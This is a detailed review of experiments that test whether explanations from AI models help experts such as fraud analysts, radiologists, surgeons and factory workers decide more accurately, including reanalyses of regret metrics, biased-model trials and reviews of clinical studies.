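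The few comparisons of novices and domain experts suggest that some effects occur in both groups, but perhaps not at the same strength. Reinhard and colleagues cite evidence that counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance among both experts and lay people. But in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations harmed non-experts the most.

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues hints at why knowledge matters. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate on the book reviews but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. Most people could judge these book reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. A radiologist, unlike a layperson, can likewise judge an obvious lung lesion without help. But on a difficult film, when help would be most valuable, the radiologist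 may be as easy to mislead as the people who read the beer reviews.

Domain knowledge helps people notice a strange explanation. A radiologist would see that a heatmap highlights a scanner tag instead of the lung, while a layperson might not. Knowledge helps less when an explanation looks right but is misleading, such as a heatmap that marks fluid when the model relied on the tag. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, cite the same work as evidence that explanations can mislead experts.

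Professionals also have more at stake than online workers, which might make them study explanations more carefully, but Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis. Other differences between people may also matter. In a study with 136 participants, *Imperfections of XAI* found that imperfect explanations changed how people relied on an AI, and that people with different cognitive styles responded differently to different kinds of explanation.

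### Questions that need no expert

Some questions don't require professionals. The users of an app that estimates the fat in a meal, for example, are the general public. Buçinca and colleagues count their second task as application-grounded for this reason, although Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve that level for domain experts. Lay participants can also show whether a display is overwhelming, as they did in the experiment with New York flats, and a display that confuses most people might well confuse doctors too.

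Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that researchers should base simplified tasks on what the real use requires. For example, someone who makes decisions with an AI has to know when not to rely on it, so Liao and colleagues suggest asking participants to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. Forward simulation does not test this ability.

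The strongest case for lay studies is that people may interpret explanations by general rules that don't depend on their profession. Yang and colleagues propose such a rule for saliency maps. They assume that people expect an AI to reason as they do, and that they compare its map with the one they would have drawn themselves:

P(answer given map) ∝ P(answer) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

Here P(answer) is the probability a person gives to each possible answer from the AI before seeing the map. The similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the AI's map matches the one the person would draw for that answer. λ controls how much a difference between the two maps matters.

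Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and someone thinks the AI has a 70% chance of answering "toaster" and a 30% chance of answering "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the person's own map for a toaster and 0.8 to their map for a quill. If λ is 4, seeing the AI's map multiplies the person's odds for "quill" by exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.2)), or about 11, which raises its probability from 30% to 83%.

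Yang and colleagues tested the rule on 89 photographs of ordinary things. Some participants outlined the regions they considered important for each answer, and others predicted the AI's answer with or without a saliency map. The rule's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the answers of people who saw the maps, even though λ was its only free parameter.

If radiologists follow the same rule, researchers could use it to screen many explanation methods without asking radiologists to test each one. But the rule depends on the maps users would draw themselves, and a layperson can't draw one for fluid in a lung. Radiologists would still have to outline the regions they consider important and say what they expect the model to answer, but only once for each film.

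## Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments on card fraud show how much the results of a test with experts can depend on its design. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed real orders from the same online retailer and saw explanations from the same three methods. In the first experiment, the analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's fraud score, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the second, they became more accurate with the score, and the explanations mostly slowed them down.

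### The first experiment

The retailer's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It gives each order a fraud score. The system automatically approves most orders with low scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 of these uncertain orders in three stages. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the order's details, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. For the next 200, they also saw the score. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The explanations came in equal shares from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP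 is a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models. TreeInterpreter follows an order down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction wherever the tree uses it.

| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Mean time per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
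| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would have given 50%. The analysts did hardly better with the score alone. The drop from 62% was significant only at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10 (*p* = 0.08).

Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose enough orders to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain this small.

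### A test closer to the job

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran the second experiment with seven changes because they thought the first differed too much from the analysts' real work.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate among reviewed orders |
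| Main measure of decisions | Accuracy | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline, or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, and irrelevant features |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same questions in every condition |
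| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

The fraud rate alone can change which condition looks best. In the first experiment, the analysts caught 36% of the frauds and wrongly declined 16% of the legitimate orders when they saw only the details. With TreeSHAP, they caught 31% and wrongly declined 12%. If they had behaved the same way at a fraud rate of 15%, they would have been right 77% of the time with the details alone and 79% with TreeSHAP, reversing the original order. The score alone would still have come last, at 72%. The artificial fraud rate can therefore explain why the analysts were most accurate without the model, but not why the score appeared to make them less accurate.

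Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual fraud rate may also have affected the analysts' behaviour. People who expect 15% of orders to be fraudulent will probably approve too many when the true share is 50%.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because someone who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the second experiment. It also weights a $10 order the same as a $1,000 one, and a wrongly declined order the same as a missed fraud.

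Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = [ (β + δλ) × *D* + *m* × *F* ] / [ (1 + λ) × *L* ]

Here *D* is the total value of the legitimate orders the analysts declined, *F* is the total value of the frauds they approved, and *L* is the total value of all legitimate orders. λ is what a customer will spend in future, as a multiple of the current order. β is the probability that a wrongly declined customer abandons the purchase, and δ is the probability that the retailer loses that customer's future spending. A missed fraud costs *m* times its value.

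Amarasinghe and colleagues set λ to 3, β to 0.5, δ to 0.1 and *m* to 3. A wrongly declined order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of its value, and a missed fraud costs three times its value. Each legitimate order could yield four times its value, with one quarter of that coming from the current sale and the rest from future sales.

Suppose two analysts review the same ten legitimate orders and one fraud, each worth $100. The possible revenue is 10 × 4 × $100 = $4,000. The first analyst misses the fraud and declines one good order, which loses $300 + $80 = $380, a regret of 9.5%. The second catches the fraud but declines two good orders, which loses $160, a regret of 4%. Both analysts made two mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 9/11.

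The printed formula has a sign error. The researchers set α, the weight for missed fraud, to −3. A negative weight makes sense for revenue, which falls when a fraud gets through, but the formula adds α to the losses, so missing a fraud would reduce the regret. The first analyst in the example would get −5.5%. The researchers probably used the correct sign in their own calculations. A rough estimate from their published error rates, with a weight of +3 and orders of equal value, gives a regret of about 9% for the condition with the score alone, and they report 8.9%.

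In a longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues explain how they chose the values. Customers returned to the retailer an average of 2.3 times a year, so the researchers estimated future spending over several years at three times the current order. They had no data to estimate β and treated both outcomes as equally likely. They based δ and the cost of a missed fraud on conversations with the analysts after the experiment. Setting the weights after collecting the data could bias the result, so they also tried costs of missed fraud from one to six times the order's value, and a range of values for the other quantities. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

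### What the analysts did

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
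| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The analysts were significantly faster and more accurate with the score than with the details alone. Their regret hardly changed, because they wrongly declined fewer good orders but missed about as many frauds, which are the more expensive mistakes. They had the highest accuracy with LIME but also the highest regret, though neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

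Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst would always get an escalated order right but would take ten more minutes. If the mean times include this penalty, as their method implies, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds without the score and 13 of the 51 seconds with it. The analysts' own work would then be only about six seconds faster.

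None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone and 24% with the score. With TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, the share rose to 27%, 33% and 36%, and the last two increases were significant. LIME would therefore have scored best on a questionnaire about confidence, although it had the highest regret. In the first experiment, the same analysts had rated LIME as significantly less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods. Jesus and colleagues thought this might be because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing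 in about 90% of them.

The placebo explanations listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address or whether the price contained a 4. The analysts rated the information much worse than when they had no explanation, although the order details and score were the same. Yet they did not escalate more orders, and their regret was about the same as with the real explanations.

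Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the placebo and real explanations led to similar decisions. This is true of regret, but the analysts caught only 30% of frauds when they saw irrelevant features, compared with 49% when they saw the score alone. Each condition had about 75 frauds, and I roughly calculate that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The irrelevant explanations may have distracted the analysts. But these explanations also came near the end of the experiment, and the analysts approved more orders as it went on, from 72% in the first stage to 86% in the placebo conditions.

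The two experiments' results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest in the second paper. They write that the first experiment found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The mistake is surprising, since Jesus is an author of both papers. The results differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raised it by 6 in the other. Chance may explain part of this difference, since the first experiment had only 200 orders in each of its two conditions.

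### How far the results go

The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped, but even with 500 orders per condition, it can't rule out a benefit that a large retailer would care about. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the data and published 90% confidence intervals. The interval for regret was 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. Together, these intervals are compatible with TreeSHAP lowering regret by about 2.4 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the total, or raising it by about 3.4.

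More orders would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't show how another retailer's analysts would respond. In the interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another checked them carefully. With three people, such habits could largely determine the average. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts' usual speeds, and they note that only these three analysts were available for this work.

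All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order. They reviewed 500 orders without the score before they saw it, so practice may explain some of the time they saved. Practice can't explain why they slowed down again when explanations were added later. But among the explanations, TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. The analysts may have learned to skip explanations by then, which makes the comparison between real and placebo explanations one of the weaker parts of the experiment.

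The analysts received no feedback on their decisions, as they would in their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading. One said that reviews would get faster if trust in the explanations grew over time. Some checked the explanations against the order details more carefully than they might have in a normal shift, which could account for part of the delay.

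A later study from Feedzai, the fraud-detection company that produced much of this work, randomised the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The cases included card payments, loan applications and pregnancies that might carry a health risk. Participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in what they substituted for a missing feature. No version significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating to about one and a half times the odds without an explanation.

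Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But they did not report whether participants accepted more of the model's mistakes, so their results are better evidence of overconfidence than of over-reliance. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the data sets were unrelated to card fraud. The professionals worked faster than the others but were no more accurate.

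The study also compared formal scores with people's reactions. The version of SHAP that replaces missing features with zero had the best deletion score, but participants were more likely to call it confusing than any other version. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

### Factory workers, security analysts and other experts

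Explanations did help experts in a factory. Besides their experiment with radiologists, Senoner and colleagues asked 48 Siemens workers to find faulty circuit boards in 200 photographs. All the workers saw a reference photograph of a good board and the model's quality score. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Average balanced accuracy was 88.6% without the heatmap and 96.3% with it, and both groups took about five seconds per board.

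The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the fraud analysts. A worker can compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on the good board and see at once whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who learns that an unusual address raised the score still has to work out whether the customer is committing fraud or sending a present. The heatmap may also have helped mainly by showing people where to look, and they don't need much professional knowledge to use that help. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

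Workers with the heatmap also rejected 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without it. However, the model's reported accuracy implies only about five mistakes on the 200 boards, so this result, like the one with radiologists, is based on few errors.

Several experiments in computer security since 2025 have measured experts' decisions, but their designs do not isolate the effect of an explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) recruited 167 security analysts to sort 25 suspicious emails. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts, a short reason for each and a statement of how accurate the agent usually was. The researchers included wrong verdicts to test whether analysts would stay alert, which many studies do not do. But the analysts in this group always saw each verdict with its reason, as did the anaesthesiologists in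 an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that picks out the relevant features of a possible network intrusion. Participants, some of whom were not professional security analysts, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly without the assistant and 86.5% when it helped once per alert. When it helped repeatedly during the same alert, accuracy was again 65.4%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 people with four alerts per condition, so a few decisions could have changed the result considerably. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) balanced the order of its conditions better, by rotating four styles of explanation. Its 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. This design can show which style works best, but not whether any style is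 better than no explanation.

Other recent studies asked experts for opinions instead of decisions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated two explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They preferred the one that traced the path of the money over the one that listed features. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), loan underwriters preferred explanations from a language model trained for the task over those from a model without that training. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to ask legal scholars whether SHAP and other explanations would satisfy European data protection law. Legal scholars are the right people to ask about compliance, but the preferences of underwriters and anti-money-laundering professionals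 are weak evidence about the quality of their decisions, given how confident the fraud analysts were with LIME.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested whether human resources managers understood an AI system that recommends job candidates. Explanations sometimes made their understanding worse. Counterfactual explanations hindered them, and so did summaries that presented the system's criteria as a human-like justification. Managers who knew more about AI were more likely to feel that explanations helped, but they understood less, possibly because they were overconfident.

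The field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) had the most realistic setting, a child protection agency where caseworkers were handling real reports about children. A tool showed them a risk score for each child and how often children with each score had later entered foster care. It did not explain why a particular child had received a high score, so the experiment tested the value of predictions, not explanations, in real work.

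## Controlled experiments with clinicians

Researchers have tested explanations with clinicians more often than with any other profession. Most of these studies are small, and many can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. In experiments that can separate the two, explanations have sometimes made clinicians a few percentage points more accurate but have seldom helped them reject the AI's wrong answers.

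*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of an AI's reading of medical images. Nearly half of the studies appeared in 2025. Of the 51 studies, 37 used feature attributions, mostly heatmaps. Eleven used example-based explanations, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, and six used concept-based ones. The median study had only ten clinicians. Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians, however good its design.

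### A mostly positive tally

The table shows how Din and colleagues classified the results of studies that measured an outcome directly. "Safety" here means whether clinicians resist an AI's wrong answers.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
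| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Decisions improved in about two-thirds of the studies that measured them. But Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI as well as with clinicians who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of adding the explanation.

The second baseline, clinicians working alone, has been much more common. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023, covering all kinds of medical data. Fourteen compared clinicians who had explained AI with clinicians working alone, only two compared explained with unexplained AI, and 16 had no comparison. Half of the 42 studies reported a positive effect and another third a mixed one. Yet 29 included no test of statistical significance,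 and none had a plan registered in advance, which would have made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

An experiment with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees shows how much the baseline matters. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked them to read 25 brain scans and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, or a lower grade. For each scan, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and finally saw a heatmap and could change their answer again.

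Surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from the AI's answer was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but the further gain from the heatmap was not (*p* = 0.35) and amounts to about one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Din and colleagues count the study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although they note elsewhere in their review that the heatmaps added no significant benefit.

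Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods by formal evaluation and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps from many slightly altered copies of an image. The resulting heatmaps still hardly changed what these surgeons decided.

The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and they ended up about as accurate as the AI, which was right on 22 of the 25 scans. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed to help because they contained no reasons or descriptions of clinical features, so surgeons had little basis for judging whether the AI might be wrong. The surgeons also rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. Among the four examples shown in the paper, a heatmap for a correct AI answer averaged 3.1 out of 10 and one for a wrong answer averaged 6.7, though Jin and colleagues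 question the recorded diagnosis for the scan with the wrong answer.

This experiment could have missed a small benefit. The AI made only three mistakes, so there were few chances to catch one, and surgeons who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

Without the middle step, the same data would have looked like a success for explainable AI. Lundberg and colleagues reported such a success in 2018. Their system warned anaesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen was likely to fall during surgery and displayed the factors behind each warning. Anaesthesiologists predicted these falls better with the system than without it. But they never saw the risk without the factors, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the warnings.

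The same gap appears in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, in which six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They read each X-ray first without the AI and then with its heatmap, but never with the AI's prediction alone. In September 2026, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez were still asking researchers, in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, to compare people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same.

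### Models with a deliberate bias

Din and colleagues write that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but their review omits at least two large randomised experiments. One is Senoner and colleagues' experiment with radiologists. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger one on biased models, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

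The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without AI, they saw six with an AI's ratings. In three of the six, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had biased on purpose. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

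The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density is a clue to age, instead of the lungs, so an alert clinician could have noticed the problem.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it rose or fell with each model, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

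| | AI's rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The estimated effect of adding heatmaps was about 1.5 points with the standard model, where the two intervals mostly overlap, and 2.3 points with the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm from the biased model, but the interval is wide enough that the heatmaps could have undone more than half of that harm or made it slightly worse. Even at the favourable end, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate with the biased model and its heatmaps than with no AI.

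This is strong evidence against the idea that a faithful heatmap will let an expert recognise a bad model. The situation resembles the earlier scanner tag example, except that real clinicians had to notice the problem. The heatmaps accurately showed what the model was using, and the clinicians surely knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. Someone who isn't used to heatmaps might see colour over the ribs and assume that the heatmap is slightly imprecise, not that the model is estimating the patient's age.

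Most of these clinicians were not specialists in reading X-rays, but an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggests that specialists have the same difficulty. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less reliant on the AI's wrong suggestions. Din and colleagues discuss this study but exclude it from their tally because the experimenters had designed the explanations by hand.

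Clinicians may also fail to look at explanations when they most need them. Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### More detail, lower accuracy

If heatmaps are too vague, one remedy might be to give clinicians more information. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, who classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. The clinicians read ten images in each of five conditions:

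1. no AI
2. the AI's classification
3. the classification and a probability for each class
4. the same information and the estimated location of the tumour
5. the same information, with the location split into areas of high and low confidence

Clinicians were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. They were right about 74% of the time with the classification alone, and adding probabilities made almost no difference. Compared with the classification alone, accuracy was 7.3 points lower when the location appeared as well (*p* = 0.005) and 6.8 points lower with the most detailed version (*p* = 0.009).

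Clinicians also took about 55% longer per image with the most detailed version than with the simplest one, and they found it harder to understand. They agreed with the AI slightly less (*p* = 0.048), while their trust in it did not change significantly. Their accuracy fell, so they were not simply rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers. Accuracy also fell with the simpler display of location, when agreement hardly changed, so general scepticism can't fully explain the drop.

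One possible reason is that the location did not explain the classification. It came from a network that traces the outline of tumours, while a second network classified the image. A clinician who saw a neat outline might have taken it as support for a diagnosis that was based on something else.

The design does not rule out other explanations. Every clinician went through the conditions in the same order, so they saw the most detailed versions last, when they may have been tired. Each condition had only ten images, so one more AI error in a set could by itself have lowered accuracy by several points. Rezaeian and colleagues also asked clinicians for their own diagnosis only if they rejected the AI's answer, and otherwise recorded that answer as theirs. This makes it easy to go along with the AI, and results might differ in a clinic that requires doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing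 the AI's.

### Agreement with wrong predictions

In another experiment, reported in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), clinicians complied with 86% of an AI's predictions across all cases, including those it got right. Din and colleagues cite this experiment as a warning about over-reliance, but they misread the 86% as the compliance rate for cases the AI had misclassified.

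Bergomi and colleagues showed ten Italian clinicians ten real COVID-19 cases each, with predictions of whether the patient needed to go to hospital or could stay at home. Five of the ten predictions were right and five were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 8.6 of the ten on average. At most five of those were right, so they accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong predictions (72%).

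The explanations may not have been the cause, because all the clinicians saw them in every case. The researchers also showed the right predictions first, which gave clinicians a reason to trust the AI before it began to make mistakes. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, but interviews with two of the clinicians suggest that the wrong predictions often involved borderline patients, for whom a sensible doctor might have chosen either option.

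Each case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that can be read as if–then rules, and a diagram from a second model that links the patient's features by probabilities. Clinicians preferred the SHAP chart in 58% of cases. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, but emergency doctors chose it only 44% of the time and often preferred the decision tree. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff already use.

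The SHAP charts were the most popular explanation and also scored best on the researchers' formal test of fidelity, matching the model's output for all 50 patients. Clinicians still accepted most of the wrong predictions that came with these charts.

Other studies have also collected clinicians' opinions of explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most of 26 medical experts preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but their answers were neutral on whether explanations had improved their trust in AI. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons compared five ways to explain how an AI had outlined the anatomy in one image from an operation.

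Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six types of AI output and were then tested on it. Many understood less than they thought. The review's 25 positive results for understanding are therefore less reassuring, since many of those studies relied on ratings.

### When the AI is right

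The next table lists six comparisons in which clinicians saw the same AI with and without an explanation. The effects for lung lesions and melanoma are measured in balanced accuracy, and the others are measured in ordinary accuracy.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Incremental effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: brain tumours, heatmap | 35 neurosurgeons and trainees | +0.8 points |
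| Jabbour and colleagues: standard model, heatmap | 457 hospital clinicians | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues: biased model, heatmap | The same 457 | +2.3 points |
| Rezaeian and colleagues: breast images, probabilities and location | 28 clinicians | −7.3 points |
| Senoner and colleagues: lung lesions, heatmap | 113 radiologists | +4.7 points |
| Melanoma experiment described earlier | 76 dermatologists | +2.8 points |

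Senoner and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses in advance, report the most favourable result. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found about 90% of the lesions, so the heatmap group's gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of healthy films when they saw only the AI's score, and on about 23% when they also saw the heatmap.

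The AI wrongly flagged only three of the 43 healthy films (7%). Radiologists could therefore avoid many false alarms by accepting its negative results more often, and seeing a heatmap with nothing suspicious on it may have led them to do so. Reducing false alarms spares patients unnecessary scans and worry, but here the benefit comes from following an AI that was right.

Several other studies fit this pattern. Din and colleagues report that mixed results for decisions often arose because explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found much the same with online workers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so any explanation that made clinicians more trusting could have produced the gain.

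Neither Senoner et al. nor Jabbour et al. included a placebo heatmap, so their results can't separate the effect of a heatmap's content from the reassurance of seeing one.

### Content that clinicians can check

Unlike a heatmap, a concept-based explanation can name a feature that the clinician can look for, such as an irregular border. This should make the model's mistakes easier to spot, since a clinician who finds no irregular border has a specific reason to doubt the model's answer.

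Limited evidence suggests that explanations based on clinical concepts help clinicians more than feature attributions do. Din and colleagues compare three studies of prostate scans. Gulum and colleagues ran two of them, each testing feature attributions with ten clinicians. In one, radiologists rated the heatmaps poorly and complained that they marked the wrong places. In the other, the explanations did not help readers detect lesions. In the third study, Hamm and colleagues gave seven readers an interactive explanation based on clinical concepts and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores for how likely a lesion was to be cancer. Differences in the models, readers or study designs could also explain the better result, and the groups were very small.

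Bashir and colleagues ran a larger study of concept-based explanations with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians examined fetal ultrasound scans with explanations that pointed out anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality, and judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. This rating does not measure how accurately they assessed the scans.

Chanda and colleagues designed explanations for melanoma diagnosis that name the features dermatologists use and mark where they appear on the skin. In their first experiment, published in 2024, these explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with unexplained AI, but not their accuracy. In the later experiment, with 76 dermatologists, accuracy rose on average, though not for every dermatologist. Familiar language therefore seems to help some experts, but it also makes an explanation more convincing,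 which is dangerous if the AI is wrong.

Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians scores for medical attributes together with prototypes, which are typical examples from the training data. Although these explanations used familiar concepts, the clinicians became more confident not only when the model was right but also when it was wrong. Din and colleagues discuss this result among the failures of feature attribution, although both the scores and the prototypes belong to the kinds of explanation they consider more promising.

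### Designs that slow acceptance

Both of the positive safety results in the review came from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted clinicians to think before accepting an answer. In one experiment, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases to compare with the current patient, instead of a heatmap justifying the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Specialists benefited most clearly, and the researchers found no sign of complacency.

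In the other experiment, published in 2025, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their diagnoses were more accurate than with the usual single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right. This comparison is the more informative of the two because both formats included help from an AI.

Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because clinicians have to actively compare alternatives. This agrees with what Buçinca and colleagues suspected from their experiments with photographs of meals. But the two medical experiments had at most 26 clinicians between them and came from the same research group. Other teams would need to repeat them before a hospital could rely on the result.

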